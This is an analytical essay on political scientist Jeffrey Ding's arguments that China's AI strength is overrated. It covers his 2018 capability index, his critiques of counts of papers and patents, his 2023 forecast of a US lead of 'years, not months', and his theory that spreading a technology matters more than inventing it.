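# Jeffrey Ding's skeptical assessments of China's AI capabilities

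## Who is Jeffrey Ding and what does he argue about China's AI?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of power between states. Since 2018 he has argued that Western observers overrate China's strength in artificial intelligence. He says counts of Chinese papers, patents and start-ups make the country's AI research and industry look better than they are. He also argues that even excellent research adds little to a country's power unless its factories, hospitals and offices adopt the technology, and he thinks China is much weaker at adoption than at invention.

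Ding recalled in a podcast interview (McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*) that he moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at age three and kept up his Chinese at a weekend school in an apartment basement. He later went to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar. The Centre for the Governance of AI was just starting up there, within the Future of Humanity Institute (a research group on long-term risks that closed in 2024), and was looking for interns, preferably Chinese speakers. The report Ding began as an intern became *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He then earned a doctorate in international relations and held a fellowship at Stanford before taking his post at George Washington University.

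Most of the texts below are listed under *Research* on Ding's website. He gave the 2019 and February 2023 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress.

| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Future of Humanity Institute | China's AI strategy, with an index of its capabilities |
| June 2019 | Testimony to the USCC | China's AI capabilities and industry |
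| February 2023 | Second testimony to the USCC | China's weakness in spreading technology |
| 2023 | "The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power", *Review of International Political Economy* | The same argument in full, with American and Soviet history |
| September 2023 | Testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | AI and national security |
| 2024 | *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Princeton University Press | Why some countries gained more than others from past industrial revolutions |

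The book won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations.

### The 2017 plan and the alarm it caused

Ding's early work responded to a burst of Western attention to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to draw level with the leading countries in AI by 2020. It was to achieve breakthroughs in selected branches of AI and make the technology a main driver of economic change by 2025, and to become the world's premier centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to reach a gross output of 150 billion renminbi in 2020 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2030, with another 10 trillion from related industries. Ding calculated that the 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years, but he had to take the starting point from a market-research firm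 and warned that the State Council might have used a different one.

Ding disagreed with the many readers abroad who thought that the plan had started China's AI push and that the central government ran it. A 2016 government plan had already put AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council acted. Two professors who advised on the plan did speak of a "Sputnik moment" in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. But as Ding pointed out to the McKinsey Global Institute, two of China's best-known facial-recognition companies, Megvii and YITU, were founded in 2011 and 2012. He added that local and provincial governments account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology. Ministries, cities, companies and laboratories were each pursuing their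 own interests. The plan is therefore much better evidence of what Beijing wanted than of what Chinese engineers could do.

The view that Ding wrote against had prominent advocates. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. He thought abundant data and hard-driving entrepreneurs, both of which China had, would now matter more than elite researchers. In a 2020 paper on whether China was beating the United States to AI supremacy, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt described China as a full peer competitor in commercial and military uses of AI. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission warned in its 2021 final report that China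 could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if nothing changed.

These warnings came as American policy toward China was hardening. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration turned to containment and restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise. One motive was the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most things a human mind can, would gain irreversible dominance.

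Lee's views are closer to Ding's than the others' are. Both think that applying AI matters more than making discoveries in it, but they disagree about whether China is good at applying it. They also disagree about data. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that data are specific to particular applications, so having the most mobile-phone users in the world does not help a company build a driverless car.

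Ding objected to the metaphor of an AI arms race. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalled how Britain and France had raced to build steam warships in the nineteenth century, when anyone could count the ironclads on each side. He said AI offers nothing comparable to count, and the real contest is over who can better absorb advances from abroad and spread them through the economy. He made this argument four years before his article on the diffusion deficit.

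### ChinAI

While researching the 2018 report, Ding found a 500-page book on China's AI strategy that hardly any Western analyst had used. The internet company Tencent had written it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Ding translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, at first occasionally and then weekly, and the emails became the ChinAI newsletter. By February 2023 it had more than 12,000 subscribers, including policymakers, scholars and journalists, according to the USCC's biography of him. Pod Engine's *ChinAI Newsletter*, a directory page for the audio edition, lists issue 377 on October 12, 2026.

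A typical issue contains a full translation of one Chinese text, with Ding's summary and comments. The texts come from trade journalists, ministries, think tanks, investors and bloggers. Occasionally he previews ten recent articles and lets readers vote on which he translates next.

The newsletter exists because knowledge about AI flows from English into Chinese, with very little flowing back. Ding (2019), in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, observed that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big news from DeepMind or OpenAI within a day or two. A well-read engineer in Beijing can therefore follow AI in both countries, while an official in Washington usually learns about Chinese AI from English-language headlines.

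Ding contrasted a headline of the time, that China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI, with an essay by Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors who had interviewed people inside Tencent. Li reported that customer data was scattered across departments that treated it as "private property". The department that ran the advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had no access to the WeChat team's data, and engineers who worked only on improving algorithms were "pitifully few". If Li was right, one of the companies richest in data could not use much of it, which weakens the case for treating China's data as a decisive asset. A writer for the platform Huxiu was similarly critical of the wider industry, finding that few Chinese companies made the underlying chips and software frameworks.

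Ding still bases his judgments on the same kind of source. In the autumn of 2025 he published *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*, a translation with analysis by Lily Li, a computer scientist. Journalists at the Chinese outlet TMTpost had interviewed twelve developers, five organisers of AI communities and seven investors. The interviewees broadly agreed that Chinese consumers and businesses will not pay for AI software, because labour is cheap and most industries have not digitised enough to use it. By the article's figures, North American businesses budget nearly ten times as much for such purchases. Kling AI, a Chinese video generator, earned 70% of its roughly $100 million in annual revenue abroad. The interviewees were far more hopeful about hardware.

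Audiences who hear Ding's thesis about China's weak adoption of AI tend to ask about its robots. He responded with *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (August 2026), which draws on an investigation by the Chinese business outlet *LatePost*. Its reporters watched one robot take 70 seconds to pick up a bearing and place it in a nearby bin. A banker told them about another that spent 15 minutes folding a towel and did not finish. Unitree, a robot maker that had just listed its shares in Shanghai, earned less than 10% of its 2025 revenue from industrial uses and over 70% from research. Some of the research customers were new centres that record robots' movements and hope to sell the recordings back to the robot makers. State-owned companies are often both shareholders in these centres and customers of them. Robot sales are therefore weaker evidence than usual that factories want the machines.

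This material is closer to events in China than most of what appears in English, and its authors have little reason to flatter or frighten an American audience. But it is journalism, based partly on unnamed investors and anecdotes, and it cannot establish how fast a whole economy adopts a technology. It can also be wrong. A reader pointed out under the issue on start-ups that the original article put Chinese AI funding in the first half of 2025 at $82 billion, whereas the database it cited showed $1.9 billion.

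Ding also chooses which articles his readers see, and a sceptic will find sceptical ones, but he does include material that challenges his view. In *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from the summer of 2026, he dismissed as misinformation reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. In the same entry, he reported that Meituan, a company better known for food delivery, had now done so, training a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. In March 2026, a Chinese report led him to retract his claim that CAICT's safety tests for AI models were shrinking in scope. He acknowledged in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that he had missed the institute's detailed tests of models that write code.

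### Two arguments

A knife factory, an example Ding likes, helps distinguish his two arguments. He once translated an article about Shuzhilian, a Chengdu company that applies machine learning to production lines. Cameras and image-recognition software can spot a flawed blade and classify the flaw. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1%, compared with 0.2% or 0.3% for similar goods in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland.

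Innovation capacity is a country's ability to produce technical advances that are new to the world, such as an image-recognition method. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread and adopt new technology across its own economy, wherever it was invented. For image recognition, that means thousands of knife makers have to buy the cameras, find people who can run the software, and rearrange their work around it. A knife maker in Chengdu gains as much from a method invented in California as from one invented in China.

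The same AI methods can be used for different tasks, such as reading X-rays and sorting parcels. This makes AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It keeps improving, has uses in most industries and leads to further inventions in them. The gains come from thousands of unglamorous changes, which Ding calls "unsexy AI".

Ding argues that the usual counts of papers, patents and companies overstate China's capacity to innovate. He first tried to measure China's gap with the United States in 2018, using an index that put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's.

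His argument about diffusion would hold even if the tallies were accurate. Ding argues that countries have historically risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies than by inventing them, and that China's capacity to diffuse technology now lags well behind its capacity to innovate. He calls this lag a diffusion deficit. In the abstract of his 2023 article, he concludes that China is "far from being an S&T [science and technology] superpower".

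Critics and admirers often conflate Ding's argument about the quality of Chinese AI with his argument about its diffusion, but different evidence bears on each. A Chinese model that matches the best American ones weakens the argument about quality but not the one about diffusion. If surveys found that Chinese businesses use AI as widely and as well as American ones, that would weaken the argument about diffusion instead. Ding's historical claim could still hold in that case, but it would then favour China.

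### What he does not claim

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ding ranked China second only to the United States in AI, considering companies, universities, laboratories and potential investment together. He described his 2018 index as a first attempt and said the relative sizes of its numbers mattered more than their exact values.

Ding's main claim is also about one kind of power. When people talk of a race with China, he likes to ask what the race is for, and his own answer is long-run economic growth. China's workforce is shrinking, so it needs more output from each hour of work, and AI might provide that. He expects growth to increase military strength eventually. But a government with a diffusion deficit can still win prestige with a famous model or cut off a rival's supply of a vital part. Ding has written about such matters separately with the political scientist Allan Dafoe,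 in a 2021 article on what makes a technology strategic, which covers dependence on foreign suppliers, and a 2023 article on how electricity changed armed forces.

Ding's skepticism assumes that AI will take time to matter. *2028* (2026), a paper published in May 2026 by the AI company Anthropic, argued that the United States and its allies have only a limited time to secure their lead over China. Ding (2026) replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that companies and armies have needed decades to absorb earlier general-purpose technologies. He conceded that AI could be different, especially if AI systems begin to speed up their own improvement, but he doubted that this would remove the delay. He cited an OpenAI team of three engineers that had built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and they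 had to redefine their jobs as designing the conditions in which AI agents operate. He argued that a whole economy would need far longer to make such changes. One reader, who said that Ding's book had shaped his thinking, objected in the comments that a single sentence on self-improving AI did not take the possibility seriously.

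## How did he measure China's AI, and did headline counts overstate it?

The AI Potential Index (AIPI) in Ding's 2018 report estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean complete control of the technology. China scored 17 and the United States 33, which is where his "about half" comes from.

### The AI Potential Index

Ding started from four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. None has a natural unit, so he used countable proxies that roughly track each driver and expressed them as shares of a world total.

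| Driver | Proxy | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the semiconductor market, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Funding of FPGA chip makers, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | *Average* | *5.8* | *46.2* |
| Data | Mobile-phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| | *Average* | *16.8* | *37.3* |
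| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| | *Average* | *25.9* | *41.1* |

FPGAs are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and AAAI is one of the main academic conferences in AI. Ding averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four results with equal weights:

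China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5

The equal weights were a convenience, since AI researchers disagreed widely about which inputs mattered most. Ding thought the index was useful mainly for testing other people's views on that question. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the search company Baidu, believed that data would decide the contest and that China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses. Suppose that data counts w times as much as each of the other drivers. The other three add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the two countries draw level when:

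20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

This gives w = 76.1 / 14.5, or about 5.25. Ding reported that data would have to matter "over four times" as much, which is true but understates his case against Lu. In a footnote, he multiplied the data score by a factor x, divided the other three by x, and got x = 2.29. The weight of data relative to any other driver is then x squared, or about 5.25, but Ding rounded each factor down to "more than 2" before multiplying them.

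The proxies are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Ding had projections that China would hold 20% of the world's data by 2020 and 30% by 2030, but he could find no matching American figures, so he counted phone users. The World Bank series he used counts subscriptions, so it gave the United States 416.7 million "users", more than its population. Phone counts also don't measure whether a company can access its own data, and Li Guofei found that Tencent's engineers often could not. Without the data driver, China's score falls to 16 and America's rises to 42.

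The funding measure is even less reliable, because China's share of venture capital was 6.6% over 2012 to 2016 but 48% in 2017 alone. Ding averaged both figures with China's share of companies. China would have scored 14 to America's 33 if he had used only the earlier funding figure, and 20 to America's 32 if he had used only the later one. China's capabilities therefore came to between 44% and 61% of America's, depending on the years used. Another estimate in the same report, from the database company IT Juzi and Tencent, put Chinese companies' share of world funding at 33% over an unspecified period.

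Half of the hardware score depends on money raised by two FPGA makers in each country. But Ding called graphics processors (GPUs) the best option for training AI, and thought China relied especially heavily on foreign suppliers for them. Four of America's ten largest chip companies specialised in GPUs, while none of China's did.

The index also includes no data on whether hospitals or factories use AI. It is relevant to Ding's argument about the quality of China's research and industry, but hardly relevant to his argument about diffusion.

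Hardware is now easier to measure. An article in *Foreign Affairs* puts American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and Chinese companies' share at around 10%. If these shares replace the old hardware scores and the other 2018 scores stay the same, the index comes to 18 for China and 38 for the United States. This calculation mixes years and definitions, but it suggests that the American lead in hardware has not shrunk.

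Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a newer composite, gives a similar ratio. It combines dozens of indicators, including research, investment, talent and policy, and lets users change the weights. In the 2025 edition, the United States scored 78.6 and China 36.95, or 47% of the American score. This is weaker support for Ding's "about half" than it appears, because Stanford's scores are not shares of a world total, its indicators are mostly different from his, and a composite can stay the same while its parts move in opposite directions. That last problem seems to have occurred here, because China has caught up considerably in models while remaining far behind in computing power.

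### Counting papers, patents and people

Ding's June 2019 testimony, printed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), contains no overall score. He had come to think that much of the alarm about China came from what he called the "AI abstraction problem". People used "AI" for anything from a branch of mathematics to a swarm of drones, so the term could support almost any claim. For example, a House subcommittee warned in 2018 that China's growing investment in AI endangered American leadership, but the only evidence it cited was China's spending on research and development in all fields.

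He proposed dividing national AI capability in three ways:

- by inputs, such as money and researchers, and outputs, such as papers and patents;
- by layer, from the basic software that developers build on, through particular technologies such as speech recognition, up to finished products;
- by field, such as computer vision or language processing.

Most of the headline counts concerned inputs and outputs, and Ding compared each measure of quantity with a measure of quality. China's patent office had received the most first filings for AI inventions since 2014. But applicants also filed only 4% of those applications in another country, compared with 32% of American and 40% of Japanese ones, and China ranked fifth for highly cited patents. One econometric study had found that Chinese subsidies for patenting inflated the count by more than 20%. China had also published more AI papers than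 the United States every year since 2006, but in 2016 Chinese papers received 15% fewer citations than the world average, while American papers received 83% more.

China's share of AI talent also looked smaller under a narrower count. Ding distinguished AI practitioners, who can apply existing software packages to a problem, from AI experts, who tend to have advanced degrees, publications and patents. Tencent counted broadly and found that China had 13% of the world's AI talent and the United States 26%. The Canadian company Element AI counted more narrowly and found 2% of experts in China and 41% in the United States.

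These measures of quality are also biased. Filing a patent abroad costs money, and a company that sells only in China has little reason to do it, so the 4% partly reflects where Chinese companies do business. Element AI relied on LinkedIn, which few Chinese researchers used, so its 2% is surely too low. A count by Tsinghua University in Beijing is better evidence, since its authors had no obvious reason to understate China's talent. They ranked China second for AI talent overall, with about 65% of the American total, and sixth for top talent. Ding also treats practitioners as less important than experts, which is odd because his later theory of diffusion implies that they matter at least as much.

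Ding's strongest figure on the layers of the industry came from a Chinese government white paper, which reported that 66% of the world's open-source AI software had its main developers in the United States and only 13% in China. Chinese start-ups and smart speakers got the attention, but they ran on tools that Google and Facebook had written.

Ding was less careful when comparing the two countries in individual fields. He ranked China ahead in facial recognition because it published 900 patents there in 2017, against fewer than 150 in the United States. He ranked America ahead in military AI because it had over 700 patents for "autonomous" or "unmanned" systems between 2003 and 2015, while China had fewer than 100. Both conclusions may be right, but the patents do not establish them, because these are raw counts of the kind he had just told the commissioners to distrust.

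### Newer evidence on quality

By 2023, counts of high-quality work were also starting to favour China. That January, a *Nikkei Asia* analysis headlined "China trounces U.S. in AI research output and quality" found that China had about 70% more papers than the United States among the most-cited tenth. In his testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) replied that such claims tended to rest on journal articles. AI moves fast, and its researchers publish their best work at conferences. The United States had produced more conference papers than China throughout the previous decade, and more heavily cited ones, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2021.

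Ding was right to look at conferences, but the American lead there was already shrinking. In his 2018 report, China's share of AAAI presentations rises from 12% in 2010 to 20.5% in 2015. The think tank MacroPolo later studied authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. In 2019, 11% of them worked in China and 59% in the United States. By 2022, the shares were 28% and 42%. Among the top 2%, 57% still worked in the United States and 12% in China. Nearly half of the top fifth had taken their first degree in China, so American laboratories owed much of their lead to researchers trained at Chinese universities.

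Citations have moved in the same direction. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, China accounted for 23.2% of AI publications in 2023 and 22.6% of all citations to AI work, so its average paper was cited about as often as the world average. In 2016, its papers were cited at a rate well below that average. Of the 100 most-cited publications of 2023, 50 came from American institutions and 34 from Chinese ones.

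So Ding was right to discount the headline counts when he did, but the discount for papers should now be much smaller. America's remaining advantage is mainly in the few papers and people that open new lines of research. Patent counts still need a larger discount, because China received almost 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023, by the same index, and nobody thinks it had that share of the world's AI ability.

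### "Years, not months"

Ding made his riskiest judgment in June 2023, when Congress was starting to consider rules for AI and opponents were warning that regulation would hand the lead to China. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Jenny Xiao and Ding answered them in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They wrote that China trailed its international competitors by "years, not months" in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

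Ding repeated the reasons for his skepticism in his Senate testimony that September. He said that Chinese laboratories waited for Western ones to pioneer new approaches, that censorship limited what a chatbot could say, and that good training text in Chinese was scarce. His main reason was that China's industry could make only chips several generations behind the best. When Ding and Xiao surveyed Chinese language models, they found 17 trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and three on Chinese ones. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have had far less computing power than good practice called for.

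In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, called it the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which had appeared in preview only four months earlier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, saw a larger gap in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), which argued for tighter controls on chips. Even so, he thought that DeepSeek had come close to American models only seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost.

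It is harder to say whether the three authors were wrong in 2023 or the facts changed afterwards. In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, Andrew Ng (2025) agreed that the United States had been significantly ahead when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and thought the gap had closed quickly since. This gives the essay some support as a description of its time. But policymakers read such estimates as a guide to the next few years, and as a guide this one had failed within twenty months.

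Most later estimates are also in months. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, put Chinese models three to six months behind US models in May 2025. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the gap at six months, according to the technology writer M. G. Siegler. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14.

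China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Stanford HAI's December 2025 policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* judged that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with their rivals elsewhere or even pulled ahead. Siegler attributes the lead to DeepSeek and to Meta's decision to abandon its own open models, Llama, and start over. The best Chinese open-weight models still trail the best American models by some months.

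These figures are imprecise. They leave out any stronger models that laboratories have not released, and a six-month lag means a bigger difference in ability when models are improving quickly. But no plausible correction would raise the estimated lag to "years". The more cautious claim in Ding's Senate testimony, that the American lead should endure, has held up so far.

Of the grounds for the forecast, censorship turned out to matter least. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that early tests of Ernie, Baidu's chatbot, confirmed fears that censorship would hold it back. But a ban on discussing national politics does little harm to a model that people use for programming, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to remove the censorship. Ding himself noted in May 2026 that the American search company Perplexity had offered a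 version of R1 with the censorship removed. The shortage of Chinese text also mattered less than he expected, because DeepSeek trained R1 largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

The argument about chips still has force. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, complains that serving customers takes up most of his company's computing power, leaving little for risky research, while OpenAI and others devote theirs to the next generation. Chinese chips have improved since PanGu-α, as Meituan's trillion-parameter model shows, but there are not enough of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) includes a prediction that closing the loopholes in American export controls would open up a lead of "years, not months".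 That is the same phrase used in 2023, but the predicted lead now depends on a policy that Washington has not adopted.

Ding told the senators that claims that American rules would let China race ahead "do not hold water". A few months' delay for safety matters very little if a rival is years behind and depends on your ideas and chips. That reasoning is much weaker when the gap is a few months, and a rule that held back American releases for half a year might well let a Chinese company draw level. But some rules need not delay anything, such as requiring a company to report accidents or to test a model while it finishes other work. And to the extent that Chinese laboratories still follow American ones into each new approach, slowing the American ones would slow them too. The opponents of regulation have a better argument than they had in 2023, but they need to show how much delay a particular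 rule would cause.

Ding does not seem to have publicly revisited the forecast. In *A Rejoinder on DeepSeek and export controls* (2025), his reply to Amodei, he objected to the assumption that AI smarter than almost all humans was one or two years away. In his May 2026 reply to Anthropic, he neither defended nor withdrew the claim about "years", but argued that even if Chinese models came close to American ones, China would not take the lead in using them.

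## Why might spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

Ding's claim that China could match American models and still not lead in using them comes from a theory of how countries rise, which he set out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In each of the three industrial revolutions the book covers, Ding finds that the country that came out ahead had spread a general-purpose technology most widely, even where a rival dominated the most glamorous new industries. He said in *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, that he does not offer this as a complete explanation.

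### From invention to productivity

A general-purpose technology does little for the economy when it first appears, because it is crude and expensive and few people know how to use it. Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024) that technologies matter only once they reach their potential users. Electricity took decades to reach them. Many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work.

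Someone had to work out such changes in factory after factory. Ding therefore gives most weight to skill infrastructure, the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to apply the technology. Most of these engineers adapt machines to local needs, agree on standards and carry methods from one industry to the next, without inventing anything new to the world. A country with many of them adopts the technology in more industries than its rivals do, and its total factor productivity, the output it gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows faster. The yearly difference can be small, but an extra half a percentage point of growth leaves productivity 22% higher after forty years than it would otherwise have been.

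Economists and political scientists have long explained the same history differently, using leading-sector theory. It holds that a country rises by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting near-monopoly profits before others catch up.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the industry is new | Decades later, once the technology has spread |
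| Which phase gives the advantage | Invention | Adoption |
| How widely growth spreads | A few industries | Most of the economy |
| Which skills matter | Deep expertise in the new industries | A wide pool of ordinary engineers |

The theories often cover the same technologies. The political scientist Daniel Drezner lists steam engines and electricity among the leading sectors in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews in *Asia Policy*. Ding treats both as general-purpose technologies. Gao (2025), reviewing *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in *Dynamis*, complains that the two categories sometimes overlap in the book. Because of this overlap, researchers can decide between the theories only by looking at when the gains from steam or electricity came and how widely they spread, not at how important these technologies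 were.

### Britain, America and Japan

Ding attributes Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to mechanization across many trades rather than to cotton, its spectacular new industry. France had better schools for elite engineers, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines, and many of them learned from night lectures at mechanics' institutes. The timing also fits his theory. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts has calculated that steam added little to British productivity growth before the 1830s. Gao thinks Ding should have said more about artisan networks and informal apprenticeships, which made up for Britain's weak formal education. If Gao is right, a good part of Britain's skill infrastructure developed without anyone setting it up.

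In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry and made most of its synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. American manufacturers used them to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers to run such factories. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen recount in the roundtable that even in chemicals, Ding sees an American advantage in applying basic processes across many industries, despite the brilliance of German inventors. America also had a huge home market and abundant raw materials, so this case alone cannot show how much the engineers contributed.

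Japan is a better test because the theories predict different outcomes there. By the 1980s, Japanese companies excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. Ding told the Economic Innovation Group (2024), a Washington think tank, that Japanese productivity had climbed from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it. But Japan never took the lead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding's explanation that American employers used computers more widely and could draw on far more software engineers and computer scientists. American productivity surged in the 1990s.

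David Kang, a specialist on East Asia, finds this plausible but thinks population and culture explain more. He argues that Japan, with about a third of America's population, would have needed three times America's output per person to match the American economy. He also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform for holding its growth to 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Kang considers Japan a poor guide to China's prospects because China has four times as many people as the United States and can match its total output with a quarter of the output per person.

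Kang's population figure for the United States, 350 million, is about 100 million too high for 1990. Ding points out in his reply that Japan had roughly half as many people as America. He adds that power depends on both economic size and efficiency. By his figures, Japan's output per head peaked at around 85% of America's and its total output at 71%, while China's total output is now about 65% of America's. He concludes that China has further to go than Japan did.

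However, Ding's figures are inconsistent. With half the population and 85% of the output per head, Japan's total output would have been a little over 40% of America's, not 71%. The 71% appears to come from market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, so Kang is right that China's size makes it a different kind of challenger. Ding's argument about efficiency is stronger, because China remains far behind. But Kang notes that, according to a figure in Ding's own book, rising total factor productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007. A country's productivity can be low and still improve quickly, and Ding's theory is about which country improves faster.

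### The Soviet Union and the statistical evidence

In his 2023 article on the diffusion deficit, Ding added the example of the Soviet Union, which was good at inventing technology but bad at using it. In the 1950s it was a pioneer of continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs without first pouring it into ingots and reheating them. By 1980 it cast only 10.7% of its steel this way, compared with 59% in Japan, which had adopted the process later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), in which Ding summarises his argument, quotes a 1969 Central Intelligence Agency assessment that found no major branch of Soviet industry in which the average technology in use was as good as in the United States or Western Europe.

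The steel figures are strong evidence that a country can invent a technology without adopting it widely. They support Ding's explanation less well, because the Soviet Union trained more engineers than the United States did. But Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas and could lose their bonuses if they stopped a mill to install new equipment. So a large pool of engineers was not enough, and incentives have to be part of the explanation too.

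Ding's statistical chapter looks beyond the great powers. He used data from 1995 to 2020 to test whether developed and emerging economies with stronger software engineering education used computers more widely. They did, which supports the link between skills and adoption. But countries that already use many computers also have more reason to train software engineers, so some of the influence may run the other way. The test also doesn't show whether the countries that adopted computers most widely went on to overtake their rivals in productivity, which is the book's larger claim.

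Ding draws on other economists for the later steps. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they once did, but that poor countries use them less intensively. They also found that these patterns of adoption account for most of the divergence in incomes since 1820. William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that places in the Americas with more engineers in the late nineteenth century are richer today. But they describe engineers as a source of innovative capacity, so their result fits either theory. Michelle Alexopoulos used new technical books as a sign that technologies were reaching the market, and found that American productivity rose in the years after more such books were published.

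### Can anyone use the theory in advance?

Drezner accepts that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he objects that people recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed the economy, so the theory explains the past without helping anyone choose what to support now. If green technologies turned out to matter more than AI, for example, a country might need quite different institutions to spread them.

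Ding replied that researchers have ways to spot such technologies early. The economist Sergio Petralia, for instance, takes the patents whose wording relates to a technology and counts how many different technical classes they fall into. Ding distrusts patent totals as a measure of China's strength, but this use of patents is more defensible because it measures a technology's range of applications rather than the number of patents filed. The objection is also much weaker now for AI, which people already use in programming, medicine and customer service, though it is unclear how much it will add to productivity.

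A harder objection, from Wei and Solingen, is that the theory should identify in advance which institutions spread technology well. Otherwise, an analyst can look at any country that succeeded, find some schools or training schemes there, and call them effective. Ding conceded that he does not specify the right arrangements. His answer is that the institutions changed, from mechanics' institutes in one period to computer science degrees in another, but their function of widening and systematising engineering knowledge stayed the same. This makes the theory more flexible but also harder to refute. The statistical chapter helps because it measures training separately from its supposed results. The historical cases are more open to the objection, because Ding knew which countries had succeeded when he chose which institutions to examine.

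Drezner also called the book "devoid of politics". New technology creates losers who may resist it, and few legislators support a policy whose benefits take thirty years to appear. Ding suggested that some governments do badly at spreading technology because help for a single industry has a small group of beneficiaries who will lobby for it, while help for adoption benefits people across the economy, most of whom do not organise. He thinks decentralised systems may respond better to changing demand for skills, but this is a hypothesis for other scholars to test. He was unapologetic about leaving the practical difficulties to policymakers, writing that his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers.

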